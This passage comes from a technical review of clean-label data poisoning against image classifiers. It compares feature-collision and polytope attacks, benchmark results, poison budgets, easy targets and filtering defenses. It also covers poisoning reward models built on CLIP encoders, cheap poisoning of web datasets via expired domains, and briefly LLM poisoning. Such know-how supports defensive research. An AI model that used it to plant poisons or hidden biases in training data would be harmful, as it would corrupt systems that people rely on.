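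The networks in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* trained on 4,800 images of each CIFAR-10 class, and the victim fine-tuned on some of the remaining images. Schwarzschild and colleagues also count this as overlapping data. The images were different, but the classes were the same, so the extractor had learned to tell frogs from ships before the victim trained a head to do so.

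Overlap of this kind does not help every attack. The polytope attack, which surrounds the target with poisons, rose from 88% to 100% success when Schwarzschild and colleagues switched to an extractor pretrained on other classes.

### Changing one condition at a time

The table shows how feature collision fared in the tests by Schwarzschild and colleagues. Each row starts again from the baseline.

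| Change to the baseline | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 92% |
| Pretraining with normalization and augmentation, using Adam | 42% |
| Pretraining with normalization and augmentation, using SGD | 51% |
| ResNet-18 instead of AlexNet | 4% |
| Perturbation bound of ε = 8 | 7% |
| Extractor pretrained on CIFAR-100 (also a ResNet-18) | 16% |
| Poisons computed on AlexNet, victim uses ResNet-18 | 4% |
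| Target mirrored at test time | 7% |

The original collision experiments used Adam without normalization or augmentation. Adam and SGD (stochastic gradient descent) are two standard methods for updating the weights. Normalization puts pixel values on a common scale, and augmentation trains the network on randomly cropped and mirrored copies of each image.

Schwarzschild and colleagues write that networks trained with SGD are significantly harder to poison. Their figures support this for the polytope attack, which succeeded 37% of the time with Adam and 12% with SGD. Feature collision succeeded slightly more often with SGD, but the difference could be due to chance. Its drop from 92% also appears with Adam, so normalization or augmentation must have caused most of that drop.

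One possible but untested cause is that the augmented networks were more accurate. Test accuracy rose from 74% to 82% with Adam and 86% with SGD, and a network that recognizes airplanes better may be less likely to misclassify the target. If the victim also augments the images during fine-tuning, the network trains mostly on cropped or mirrored copies of the poisons. The attacker computed the collision for one exact arrangement of pixels, so the features of a cropped copy may no longer match the target's.

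The attack almost never succeeded after the switch to ResNet-18. This fits the argument in *Poison Frogs!* that only a network of moderate size cannot separate varied, watermarked poisons from the target. ResNet-18 is deeper than the small AlexNet and, without augmentation, classified 87% of test images correctly. Alternatively, the search may have failed to produce a close collision on ResNet-18. The baseline attack used a fixed step size and at most 1,200 iterations, which may suit AlexNet better. Schwarzschild and colleagues report no feature distances for this test, so both explanations remain possible.

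A rate of 4% is also close to the rate expected without any attack. ResNet-18 mislabels 13% of clean test images. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, the model would already assign the base-class label to about 1.4% of random targets.

In the black-box test, the attacker computed the poisons on AlexNet and the victim used ResNet-18. The success rate was again 4%. The attack did no better against ResNet-18 when the attacker knew the architecture, so this test can't show how much not knowing it lowers the success rate.

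The result for separate pretraining data has a similar problem. Schwarzschild and colleagues pretrained the extractor on CIFAR-100, which shares no classes with CIFAR-10, but they also replaced AlexNet with ResNet-18. The 16% success rate is lower than the baseline but higher than the 4% for a ResNet-18 pretrained on CIFAR-10, so the change of architecture could explain the whole drop, and separate pretraining may even have helped the attacker. However, they also trained the CIFAR-100 network with augmentation, so the difference between the two ResNet-18 results may not be due to the pretraining data alone.

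As noted earlier, the drop at ε = 8 could come from the restricted search, the loss of most of the watermark, or both.

Schwarzschild and colleagues could not rephotograph the objects in CIFAR-10, so they flipped each target horizontally after training as a substitute for a new photograph. Two causes seem likely for the attack's fragility to flips. The baseline AlexNet had never trained on mirrored images, so its features for the two versions of the target may differ a lot. The flip also means that the watermark no longer lines up with the airplane. Networks trained with mirrored copies might treat the two versions as more alike, which would make the attack less fragile to flips, though not necessarily to a new angle or different light.

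### The benchmark

Schwarzschild and colleagues' 2021 benchmark combines several of the stricter conditions. All poisons must stay within ε = 8 of their base images, which rules out an ordinary 30% watermark. The pretraining and fine-tuning data contain different classes. The victim trains with SGD, normalization and augmentation, which crops and mirrors the poisons along with the clean images. Every attack uses the same randomly drawn targets and base images.

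The attacker receives the weights of one pretrained network. In the white-box test, the victim uses this same network as a frozen extractor and trains only a linear head. In the black-box test, the victim uses two other architectures, and the score is the average across the two. The benchmark also includes training from scratch but not end-to-end fine-tuning, so its transfer scores can be compared with the earlier frozen-extractor results but not with the 92% baseline.

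For CIFAR-10, the extractors are pretrained on CIFAR-100. The victim then trains a head on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 250 per class, including 25 poisons. Pretraining helps with so few images. A ResNet-18 reached 80% test accuracy with the pretrained extractor and 60% when trained from scratch. For TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the extractors are pretrained on the first 100 classes and the victim uses the other 100, with 250 poisons.

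The table gives the main scores for feature collision beside the best score of any of the six attacks in the benchmark.

| Test | Victim network | Poisons | Feature collision | Best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, frozen, white-box | ResNet-18 | 25 | 22% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10, frozen, black-box | VGG11, MobileNetV2 | 25 | 7% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-10, from scratch | ResNet-18, VGG11, MobileNetV2 | 500 | 1.33% | 26% |
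| TinyImageNet, frozen, white-box | VGG16 | 250 | 49% | 100% |
| TinyImageNet, frozen, black-box | ResNet-34, MobileNetV2 | 250 | 2% | 10.5% |
| TinyImageNet, from scratch | VGG16 | 250 | 4% | 44% |

The white-box score of 22% is far below the 100% in the dog-and-fish experiment, although in both cases the victim froze an extractor that the attacker knew. Schwarzschild and colleagues do not isolate the reasons, but several differences between the set-ups should matter. A CIFAR-10 picture has only 3,072 pixel values, or six for each of a ResNet-18's 512 features. A color photograph of 300 by 300 pixels has about 132 for each of InceptionV3's 2,048 features, which gives the attacker more room to produce a close collision with small changes. The dog-and-fish head also had only two classes and more weights than training examples, while the benchmark's head has ten classes and fewer features than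 training images. Augmentation also disturbs the poisons' features, even when the extractor is frozen.

A frozen extractor is still vulnerable under these conditions. Bullseye Polytope scored 85% in the same CIFAR-10 test and 100% on TinyImageNet, so feature collision's low scores are partly due to the weakness of that method.

Ordinary classification errors may account for part of the 7% black-box score. The heads on VGG11 and MobileNetV2 mislabel about 25% and 20% of clean test images, respectively. If these errors are spread evenly over the wrong classes, about 2.5% of targets would receive the base-class label without any poison, unless the benchmark excludes targets that the clean network already gets wrong. The poison probably has a real but small effect.

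The from-scratch score for CIFAR-10 is 4 successes in 300 trials, none of them against ResNet-18. Networks that mislabel 5% to 7% of clean images would give the base-class label to roughly two of 300 targets even without poisoning. The 4% score on TinyImageNet is one success in 25 trials. Neither result is evidence that collisions work against training from scratch.

The white-box score is higher on TinyImageNet, which has larger images, but this victim also trained on 250 poisons instead of 25, used a different network and distinguished 100 classes. Comparing the two scores therefore does not isolate the effect of image size.

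### Conflicting versions of two scores

The paper's main table gives 22% for the white-box test on CIFAR-10 and 7% for the black-box test, but a table in its appendix gives 16% and 3.5% for what appear to be the same tests. Another appendix experiment in the benchmark setting also gives 22% for 25 poisons, which supports the main table. With 100 trials each, the two white-box figures differ by only slightly more than chance would typically produce, so they could come from different runs. Which table is used matters more for the black-box score, because 3.5% is hardly above the estimated rate without an attack.

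The paper reports a 2% success rate in both places for the black-box test on TinyImageNet, but the project website by Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues reports 32%, a difference too large to be due to chance. The higher figure would make feature collision by far the best black-box attack on that dataset.

The error margin in the paper supports the lower figure, 2%. Schwarzschild and colleagues report a margin of 5 points whenever a test has fewer than five successes or failures, and they report that margin for the 2%. A rate of 32% in 100 trials would have a margin of 4.7. The 2% is therefore unlikely to be a simple misprint in the paper, although the figure on the website could still be a later correction.

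### Why a collision seldom carries over to another extractor

The attacker uses the gradient of one feature extractor to find pixel changes that strongly affect that extractor's output. The same changes may have little effect on a different extractor.

A variation on the earlier toy network shows the effect. In the original, network A, adding 0.2 of a faint pattern with a weight of 10 raises a frog's feature from −1 to the airplane's value of 1. Network B gives ordinary airplanes and frogs the same features as network A does, but it ignores this pattern and gives a weight of 10 to a different one. A poison made for network A therefore still has a feature of −1 in network B, like any other frog.

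If the attacker knows both networks, they can add 0.2 of each pattern, and the poison collides in both. It may then collide in networks that the attacker has never seen. Network C, with a weight of 5 on each pattern, gives the poison a feature of

−1 + 5 × 0.2 + 5 × 0.2 = 1

A poison made for network A alone would reach only 0 in network C. If network D responds to neither pattern, both poisons stay at −1.

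Designing a poison to work on more networks can weaken the attack on each one. Suppose the perturbation bound limits the patterns for networks A and B to a combined total of 0.2. The attacker can add 0.1 of each, which raises the feature to 0 in both networks. A poison made only for network A could use the full 0.2 on that network's pattern and raise the feature to 1 there.

*Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* gives one reason to expect that a joint collision is possible. Research on evasion attacks had found that networks trained on the same dataset share some of the changes that fool them. The paper extends the collision formula to *m* networks and *k* poisons by minimizing

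Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> ‖*f*<sub>i</sub>(*p*<sub>j</sub>) − *f*<sub>i</sub>(*t*)‖² / ‖*f*<sub>i</sub>(*t*)‖²

where *i* runs over the networks and *j* over the poisons. Dividing by ‖*f*<sub>i</sub>(*t*)‖² prevents a network with long feature vectors or large feature values from dominating the sum.

The experiment used 18 substitute networks, three for each of six architectures. The attacker also used dropout, which switched off random neurons at each step of the search, so that the poisons had to work on slightly different networks each time. The attacker again used five pictures of ships as poisons against each of 50 frogs, but here the victim froze the extractor.

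Feature collision did not exceed a 50% success rate on any of the eight victim networks, while the polytope attack reached about 50% or more on most. Six of the victims had the same architectures as the substitutes but different random starting weights. All the networks were trained on the same images, and the perturbation bound was ε = 25.5, more than three times the benchmark's. Even with these advantages, knowing the architecture did not make up for not knowing the exact weights. The attack therefore depends heavily on victims who download a public network and leave its weights unchanged.

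The paper attributes the weakness to differences between feature spaces. Poisons that collide with the target in every substitute network will probably miss it in a network outside that group, and memory limits how many substitutes an attacker can use. In one example, dropout lowered the best loss that feature collision reached on a victim network, but it helped the polytope attack much more.

Schwarzschild and colleagues found a larger benefit when they computed collisions on several architectures in the benchmark setting. These tests used more than the standard 25 poisons.

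| Poisons | Computed on | White-box success | Black-box success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | One network | 23% | 7% |
| 50 | Several networks | 17% | 19.5% |
| 250 | One network | 93% | 17% |
| 250 | Several networks | 79% | 69% |

With 250 poisons, the attacker lost 14 points on the known network and gained 52 on the others. This trade-off resembles the one in the toy example, but that many poisons equals the number of images the victim has in an entire class. The description of the test does not list the networks the attacker used. If they included VGG11 and MobileNetV2, the attacker had already used the victims' architectures, and the 69% would overstate the transfer to a new one.

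Schwarzschild and colleagues consider the 2019 comparison between the two attacks incomplete. In their black-box tests on several networks, the attacks scored similarly with 50 poisons (19.5% for feature collision and 22% for the polytope attack). With 250 poisons, feature collision scored 69% and the polytope attack 37%. The finding that polytopes transfer better may therefore hold only for small numbers of poisons.

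### Recent tests and current image encoders

The newest measurements, reported by Han and colleagues in October 2026, still use a conventional image classifier, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They follow the benchmark's protocol with 500 poisons and an extractor that the attacker knew. Without a defense, feature collision succeeded in 3 of 20 trials at ε = 8, 5 at ε = 16 and 7 at ε = 22. Bullseye Polytope succeeded in at least 19 of 20 at every bound.

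The 15% at ε = 8 is compatible with the benchmark's 22%, given the small number of trials. However, Han and colleagues do not state what data their extractor was trained on, so the two results may come from different kinds of transfer learning. Their undefended classifiers reached about 94.6% accuracy, compared with 80% for the benchmark's frozen ResNet-18. More training images could explain part of this difference, but a ResNet-18 pretrained on CIFAR-10 itself reaches 95%, so their extractor may already have learned the same classes.

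Many current systems use a different kind of extractor, usually called an encoder. CLIP, for example, learns by matching images with captions, and self-supervised encoders learn from unlabeled images. Some vision-language models pass the output of a frozen image encoder to a language model. If a builder freezes a public encoder of this kind and trains a small classifier on its output, the attacker has the white-box access that feature collision requires. A brief search found no tests of single-target collisions against these encoders from 2025 or 2026.

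Recent studies of CLIP mostly address poisoning during pretraining. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) studies poisoned text in the pretraining data and does not cover downstream fine-tuning. *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (2025) includes one kind of attacker who, like a collision attacker, wants a particular test image misclassified. This attacker adds images with captions for the wrong class to the pretraining data, which changes the encoder itself, whereas a collision attacker takes the encoder as given.

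In *The Alignment Illusion*, Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test, using collisions to influence image generators. Developers often train these generators with a reward model, which scores pictures by human preferences. Each reward model in the study had a small trainable network on top of a frozen CLIP or BLIP encoder (BLIP is another network trained on images and text). This structure resembles a frozen extractor with a new head.

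In one test, the attacker wanted the reward model to favor strawberries whenever a prompt mentioned fruit. They used the clipped collision at ε = 8 to alter a good picture of other fruit until its features approached those of a strawberry picture, then submitted it for comparison with a worse picture. Annotators would naturally prefer the better picture, so the reward model would learn to associate strawberry features with a high score without anyone recording a false preference.

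Poisons made up 2% of the preference data. After poisoning, the reward model scored the strawberry picture higher in 100% of test pairs with CLIP, up from 56%, and in 98% with BLIP, up from 52%. Across six such goals, the poisoned models scored the attacker's concept higher in 88% to 100% of pairs. In a small blind study, annotators flagged one of 120 altered pictures as anomalous.

Duan and colleagues also varied the perturbation bound ε from 2 to 32 and found that the feature distance fell sharply up to about ε = 8 and then leveled off. Close collisions are therefore feasible in at least some modern encoders without large pixel changes. But the attack taught the reward model a general preference for a concept and did not require any single picture to receive a particular label, so its success rates do not measure how often a classifier built on CLIP would mislabel one chosen photograph.

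## How many poisons are needed, and which targets are easiest

Most of the success rates so far come from attacks with a fixed number of poisons, usually 25 or 50. Shafahi and colleagues also varied the number while fine-tuning every layer of their small AlexNet on CIFAR-10. They tried between 1 and 70 poisons, in steps of 5, with 30 trials at each step. Each trial used a random target, and each poison was made from a different random base image with a watermark of the target at 20% or 30% opacity. The attack was more effective at 30%.

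The success rate rose steadily with the number of poisons. With 50 poisons, attacks using altered dog images against a bird target succeeded about 60% of the time, and those using altered frog images against an airplane target succeeded 53% of the time. With 30 trials, chance typically shifts a rate near 60% by about 9 percentage points, so the overall rise is clear, but the gain from adding five more poisons can't be measured precisely.

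The number of poisons needed may also depend on how long the victim trains. Schwarzschild and colleagues used 50 poisons on the same pair of classes, frogs against airplanes, and succeeded 80% of the time. Their victim fine-tuned for 20 epochs instead of 10, which may have given the poisons more influence, though no experiment isolates the cause. A better method of computing the poisons also reduces the number needed. *MetaPoison* needed about 25 for a 100% success rate under the 2018 fine-tuning conditions.

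### More poisons in a training set of fixed size

For frozen extractors, the clearest evidence comes from the white-box test in Schwarzschild and colleagues' CIFAR-10 benchmark, where they increased the number of poisons while keeping the training set at 2,500 images, 250 per class.

| Poisons | Share of the training set | Share of the base class | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1% | 10% | 22% |
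| 50 | 2% | 20% | 23% |
| 100 | 4% | 40% | 59% |
| 250 | 10% | 100% | 93% |

The attack in the last row is extreme because its 250 poisons, all from the base class, replace every image the victim has of that class. If the base class is "frog", the head never trains on an ordinary frog, and every image labeled "frog" has features pushed toward those of the target. The head would probably also recognize ordinary frogs less well, which could alert the victim. The 93% therefore shows what the method can do with an unlimited supply of poisons, but it is weak evidence of how well a discreet attack would work.

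Schwarzschild and colleagues remark that larger poison budgets almost always brought only small gains. The polytope attack's success rate, for example, rose only from 24% with 50 poisons to 49% with 250. Feature collision is the main exception. Against unknown networks, 100 collision poisons succeeded 5% of the time if the attacker computed them on one network and 33% if the attacker used several.

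### Number or percentage

Poisoning studies usually state the attacker's budget as a percentage of the training data. Schwarzschild and colleagues argue that this percentage is not useful for comparing attacks. They tested the claim by keeping the share of poisons at 1% and changing the size of the training set. The table gives the results for feature collision, with blanks for sizes they did not test.

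| Training images | Poisons | Frozen extractor | End-to-end fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 2.3% | 46% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 14% | 47% |
| 2,500 | 25 | 22% | 67% |
| 5,000 | 50 | 10% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 23% | 72% |
| 20,000 | 200 | | 76% |
| 25,000 | 250 | 14% | |
| 30,000 | 300 | | 72% |
| 40,000 | 400 | | 80% |
| 50,000 | 500 | 18% | 78% |

With a frozen extractor, the percentage predicts the success of feature collision fairly well. From 1,000 images upward, success rates range from 10% to 23% with no trend. This spread is only a little wider than chance would produce with 100 trials each. Han and colleagues (2026) measured a rate in the same range, 15%, using 500 poisons at ε = 8.

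The number of poisons is a much worse predictor of the attack's success. With 250 poisons, the attack succeeded 93% of the time among 2,500 images and 14% of the time among 25,000. With 100 poisons, the rate was 59% among 2,500 images and 23% among 10,000.

The least-squares model of a linear head explains why a larger clean set requires more poisons. The attacker needs more than *m*/*h* exact collisions, where *m* is the target's clean score and *h* its leverage. Ten times as many clean images of the same kinds constrain the target's score about ten times as strongly, so *h* falls to about a tenth, while *m* need not change much. In the earlier example with *m* = 0.8 and *h* = 0.05, the number of poisons needed would rise from 17 to 161, about the same share of the larger set.

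The ratio of poisons to clean images of the target's true class follows the same pattern. It is 250 to 250 among 2,500 images and 250 to 2,500 among 25,000.

The smallest training set fits this explanation less well. It has 500 images, fewer than the 512 features of a ResNet-18, so some directions in feature space contain no clean data and the leverage could be very high. Yet its success rate of 2.3% was the lowest in the series, possibly because the poisons matched the target poorly in those directions. The reported rate is also odd, because 100 trials can only give a whole-number percentage.

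Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose a similar proportion as a general limit on defenses. They conjecture that if even the most data-efficient learner needs *n* clean examples to classify a particular test input correctly, no defense can tolerate more than *N*/*n* poisons in a training set of *N* images, up to a constant factor. With that many poisons, a random sample of *n* training images would contain about one poison on average, so a sample just large enough to learn from would tend to be contaminated.

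Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture for several simplified tasks. In one, which resembles training on a frozen extractor with perfect features, the images of *c* classes form *c* separate clusters, and the learner must match each cluster to its label. The learner needs a number of examples proportional to *c*, so the number of poisons that defeats it is proportional to *N*/*c*, the size of one class. One class in the benchmark has 250 images, but the match with the 93% row is suggestive at best, because the constant factor is unknown and the proof assumes a stronger attacker, who can insert and remove any examples.

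The number of poisons needed does not always grow in proportion to the clean data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that nearly the same number sufficed for language models of very different sizes, although the largest trained on 20 times as much clean data. This result is consistent with the least-squares rule, because clean data that have nothing in common with the poisons do not lower *h*. A constant number is less likely to suffice for a collision attack, because its target is an ordinary photograph and a larger dataset will usually contain more pictures like it.

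The results for end-to-end fine-tuning support Schwarzschild and colleagues more strongly. With poisons held at 1% of the training set, the success rate rose from 46% to 78% as the set grew, far more than chance would explain with about 50 trials at each size. More poisons also mean more varied base images, which this version of the attack needs.

Longer training may be another cause. If every victim network trained for the baseline's 20 epochs in minibatches of 128, it made 80 updates on the set of 500 images but 7,820 on the full 50,000. The average minibatch contained about one poison in both cases, so the poisons could move the target in many more updates on the larger set. A test with a fixed number of updates could separate the effect of longer training from the effect of more poisons, but the researchers did not run one.

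These end-to-end figures are also hard to reconcile with the baseline, in which 50 poisons among 50,000 images succeeded 92% of the time. Ten times as many poisons in a set of the same size should not lower the rate to 78%. The gap is about twice the typical chance error, so the two tests may have differed in some way the paper does not describe.

The criticism of percentages is strongest for comparisons between attacks, because the ranking can change with the size of the dataset even when the percentage stays the same. With a frozen extractor and 1% of the data poisoned, the polytope attack had a higher success rate than feature collision with 2,500 training images (33% against 22%), but a lower one with 50,000 (4% against 18%).

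### What an attacker could place

To estimate how many poisons an attacker could get into a victim's data, Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 class names and counted how many of the first 100 results came from each source. The largest source supplied about 8 results on average, ranging from 5 for "frog" to 14 for "dog". The five largest sources together supplied only 20 of the results for "frog" and 36 for "dog".

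An attacker who controlled the largest source for one class could therefore poison roughly 5% to 14% of that class. In the benchmark, feature collision succeeded 22% of the time when it poisoned 25 images, or 10% of a class. The 59% rate required poisoning 40% of the class. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that 25 poisons out of 250 images is already a large budget. They add that in a task with 1,000 classes, such as ImageNet, poisoning 10% of one class would alter only 0.01% of the dataset.

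The search study assumes that the attacker already owns one of the websites. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied a cheaper route, buying expired domains. Many large datasets are lists of addresses from which each user downloads the images separately, so a domain's new owner can serve different images from the old addresses. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images. For $1,000 per dataset, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of each of the ten datasets they examined.

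Three of those datasets contain faces labeled with names, which is close to the face-recognition case that makes targeted poisoning worrying. The attacker could also choose domains that host images with a particular label, to concentrate the poisons in one class.

But this attacker hardly needs a feature collision. The dataset's maintainers fix the labels before the attacker replaces the images, so the attacker could serve the target photograph itself under the label "frog". The attacker would need to disguise the photograph only if the victim inspected the downloaded images. Carlini and colleagues similarly note that attacks on uncurated datasets do not have to escape human notice. Collision poisons are most useful against people who check their data, but those people are also less likely to accept hundreds of images from one source.

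Poisoning datasets through expired domains has also become harder. After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six of the ten datasets adopted integrity checks, which compare each download with a fingerprint of the original image to detect replacements.

### Outliers as targets

An attacker who cannot add more poisons may be able to choose an easier target. Shafahi and colleagues tested this on the 50 airplanes that the clean network classified correctly but with the lowest confidence. With 50 watermarked frogs per attack, they succeeded against 70% of these airplanes, compared with 53% of randomly chosen ones.

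They give two reasons why such targets should be easier. Outliers lie far from most training images, so the decision boundary can change around them without much effect on overall accuracy. Images near the boundary need a smaller change to cross it. In the least-squares model, a target far from the clean data has a high *h*, and one close to the boundary has a low *m*. Either lowers the number of poisons needed. Selecting airplanes by low confidence tests closeness to the boundary more directly than distance from other images.

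If the 53% comes from 30 trials, like the other points on the curves, a 17-point difference could well arise by chance.

### Predicting which images can be flipped

Xu and colleagues ran a much larger study of target difficulty. They tested gradient matching against networks trained from scratch, feature collision against frozen extractors, and Bullseye Polytope in both settings, so only part of their evidence concerns feature collision.

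Their main predictor is ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA), which measures how consistently clean networks classify a test image during training:

EPA = (1/*MN*) Σ<sub>m</sub> Σ<sub>n</sub> [1 if network *m* classifies *t* correctly after epoch *n*, otherwise 0]

EPA was computed from *M* = 100 clean CIFAR-10 networks, each trained for *N* = 40 epochs from different random starting weights. An image that every network classifies correctly from the first epoch onward has an EPA of 1. For frozen extractors, EPA used the probability that the head gave to the correct class instead of the count of correct answers.

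In the frozen-extractor test, Xu and colleagues compared the 50 test images with the highest EPA to the 50 with the lowest. The table gives the success rates with 1% of the data poisoned.

| Targets | Feature collision | Bullseye Polytope |
|---|---|---|
| Highest EPA | 1.2% | 49.8% |
| Lowest EPA | 28.4% | 94.7% |

Feature collision almost never worked against the hardest targets. The choice of method mattered more than the choice of target, since Bullseye Polytope succeeded more often against the hardest targets than feature collision did against the easiest.

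Success also depends on the base class. In successful collision attacks, the clean head had already given the base class an average probability of 14%, compared with about 1% in failed attacks. On the easiest targets, the attack raised this probability by only 16 percentage points on average, which is rarely enough unless the base class was already a serious alternative. An attacker who must target one particular photograph but doesn't need a specific wrong label could therefore improve the odds by choosing a base class that the classifier already tends to confuse with the true class.

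Xu and colleagues found that a network's confidence at the end of training did not predict whether gradient matching could make it classify an airplane as a bird. The attack succeeded 47% of the time against images with an average EPA of 0.996 and 91% of the time against images with an average EPA of 0.925, although final confidence was slightly higher for the second group (0.9999 against 0.9985). The network classified both groups with near certainty, whereas the outlier test by Shafahi and colleagues covered a much wider range of confidence, comparing the least confidently classified airplanes with random ones. Low final confidence may therefore still identify easy targets.

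EPA is also less informative for ordinary images than for images with very high or very low EPA. Among 200 randomly chosen airplanes, its correlation with the success rate was −0.51 for Bullseye Polytope and only −0.14 for gradient matching. Some of the apparent effect in the from-scratch tests probably comes from images that clean networks already misclassify. One car in the low-EPA group had an EPA of 0.03, so clean networks almost never recognized it. The frozen-extractor test avoids this problem by excluding images that any clean head misclassified at the end of training.

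Adding poisons did not make hard targets as vulnerable as easy ones. In a from-scratch test of gradient matching on ten images of each kind, attacks on hard (high-EPA) targets succeeded 64% of the time with 1% of the data poisoned and 73% with 5%. Attacks on easy (low-EPA) targets already succeeded 70% of the time with 0.1%. The least-squares model predicts this sort of limit when poisons imitate the target imperfectly, but the comparison is indirect because Xu and colleagues did not vary the share of data poisoned for feature collision.

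They also propose two measures that take the desired wrong label into account. The poisoning distance, δ, is the smallest single gradient step that would make a clean network give the target that label:

δ = min{η > 0 : the network with weights θ − η*g* assigns *t* to the base class}

Here θ is the clean weights, and *g* is the gradient of the loss on the target when it is labeled as the base class. A small δ means the weights need to change only a little. The other measure, τ, estimates the smallest share of poisoned data that could lead training to those changed weights. Calculating δ requires only the trained network, while τ also requires the clean training data.

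For each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, Xu and colleagues compared the wrong labels that gradient matching induced most and least often. On average, δ and τ each differed in the expected direction for eight of the ten classes. They did not report this comparison for feature collision. With a frozen extractor, an attacker would need only the extractor to create the collision, but would also need the victim's trained head to calculate δ.

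A defender has easier access to all these measures and could use them to decide which images deserve extra protection. Xu and colleagues recommend this, and also ask researchers to report success rates on the hardest targets instead of averages over random ones. Hard targets test an attack method more strictly, but the owner of a classifier should care at least as much about the easiest targets, because an attacker with a free choice will pick those.

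The predictor may not carry over to other datasets. Low-EPA targets were expected to be easier to attack, but on TinyImageNet, gradient matching toward one of two wrong labels succeeded against only 25% of them, compared with 66% of high-EPA targets. Xu and colleagues attribute this to underfitting, since each class has only 500 training images and the networks' predictions fluctuate too much during training to be reliable.

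## Detecting and removing collision poisons

When a poison image collides closely with its target, most of its nearest neighbors in feature space have a different label. The altered frog, for example, is still labeled "frog", but the pretrained network maps it among the airplanes. A defender with the same feature extractor can check every image for this mismatch before training, without knowing which photograph is the target.

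### Comparing each label with its neighbors

*Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) describes a filter, Deep k-NN, that computes the feature vector of every training image and finds the *k* images with the closest feature vectors. If the image's label is not the most common one among these neighbors, the filter removes the image. The victim then trains on the rest.

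Suppose that *k* = 5 and two poison frogs collide with the same airplane. Each poison's five nearest neighbors are the other poison and four real airplanes. The vote is four to one for "airplane", so the filter removes both poisons. An ordinary frog has mostly frogs around it, so the filter keeps it. With four poisons, the filter fails, because each poison can have the other three among its five neighbors, and "frog" wins three to two. Raising *k* to 9 adds four more airplanes, and the vote becomes six to three for "airplane".

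Peri and colleagues therefore want *k* to be more than twice the number of poisons. Because a defender doesn't know that number, Peri and colleagues recommend setting *k* to between one and two times the number of images in the largest class. In their tests on polytope poisons, larger values removed too many clean images, and test accuracy dropped sharply once *k* exceeded four times the class size.

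The filter also needs enough airplane images to outnumber the poisons. It became less reliable when the target's class had fewer than about 70% as many images as the other classes. Duplicating the smaller class's images until the classes were the same size made the filter almost perfect again. In Schwarzschild and colleagues' most extreme test, which had 250 poisons and 250 clean images of the target's class, airplanes could outnumber poisons by at most one in the filter's vote.

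Peri and colleagues tested the filter on feature collision by repeating the 2018 fine-tuning attack on the small AlexNet, with 16 sets of 50 watermarked poisons. They set *k* to 5,000, the number of CIFAR-10 training images per class. The filter removed 799 of the 800 poisons and 0.6% of the clean images, and all 16 attacks failed. A simpler filter, which removed the 1% of each class farthest from the class average, found only 395 poisons and stopped half of the attacks.

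Peri and colleagues tested Deep k-NN under conditions that favored it. They counted only attacks that had succeeded without a defense, and the attack penalized pixel changes instead of setting a hard limit on them. Most of the poisons were therefore probably close to the target in feature space, where the filter can find them.

### Dropping isolated examples during training

A second defense, EPIC, compares gradients instead of feature vectors. In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) observed that the poisons responsible for an attack's success tend to become isolated in gradient space from other images with the same label. Frog images that the network classifies well produce small, similar gradients, while one that it represents as an airplane produces a large error and an unusual gradient.

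EPIC first trains the network on all the data for a few epochs. For each image, it then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the features that enter the final layer. Within each class, it picks training images, called medoids, so that every image has a medoid with a similar gradient. It assigns each image to its closest medoid and drops any medoid with no other image assigned to it. EPIC then continues training on the remaining images and repeats the procedure at regular intervals. In the experiments, the medoids made up 10% to 30% of the data.

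Yang and colleagues tested EPIC on 20 feature-collision attacks against a frozen extractor. They used a pixel penalty because a hard bound of ε = 8 would have greatly weakened the attack. With EPIC, attack success fell from 40% to 0% and accuracy rose from 94.68% to 94.81%. They also prove a bound on how much the dropped images can disturb training, but it does not guarantee that EPIC finds the poisons.

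Yang and colleagues say the poisons are isolated because each starts from a different base image and approaches the target's gradient by a different route. This suggests that EPIC could fail if many poisons collided with the target exactly, because a linear head would give them all the same gradient and they would form a cluster that EPIC keeps. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker who knows about EPIC would need to produce such clusters, but they expect this to be difficult and did not test an attack designed to do it.

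### Using a few known poisons

In their 2026 paper, Han and colleagues instead assume that their defense, SAGE, has a small set of images already verified by an expert, including some confirmed poisons. For CIFAR-10, the default set has 22 images: two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisons from the base class.

A classifier trained on the 22 verified images would overfit, so SAGE fits nothing to them and instead trains a feature extractor on a separate dataset, CIFAR-100. The extractor is a ResNet-18 with two extra layers and a 256-dimensional output. In each training step, Han and colleagues draw four groups of 200 images, each with two images per class. Each group in turn serves as the reference, and the extractor has to predict the labels of the other images from their similarity to the reference images. This teaches the extractor to place similar images close together,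 which ordinary classification training does not directly do.

SAGE then freezes the extractor and gives every unverified training image *x* a poison score:

*ĝ*(*x*) = Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(τ · sim(*x*, *j*)) *g*<sub>j</sub> / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(τ · sim(*x*, *j*))

The sums run over the verified images. *g*<sub>j</sub> is 1 for a poison and 0 for a clean image, and sim is the cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two feature vectors point in the same direction. The constant τ, learned with the extractor, controls how much more weight the closest images get in the vote. SAGE removes images that score 0.5 or more.

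An image that is equally similar to all 22 verified images scores 2/22, or about 0.09. For an image to score 0.5, the average poison must carry ten times the weight of the average clean image. If τ = 13, an image with a similarity of 0.9 to both poisons and 0.5 to every clean image scores 0.95, and SAGE removes it. If its similarity to the poisons were only 0.6, it would score 0.27 and SAGE would keep it.

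The paper's appendix gives two values of τ for what appears to be the same configuration, about 13 in one table and 3.5 in another. In this simplified case, the higher value requires a similarity gap of about 0.18, and the lower one requires about 0.65.

### The 2026 comparison

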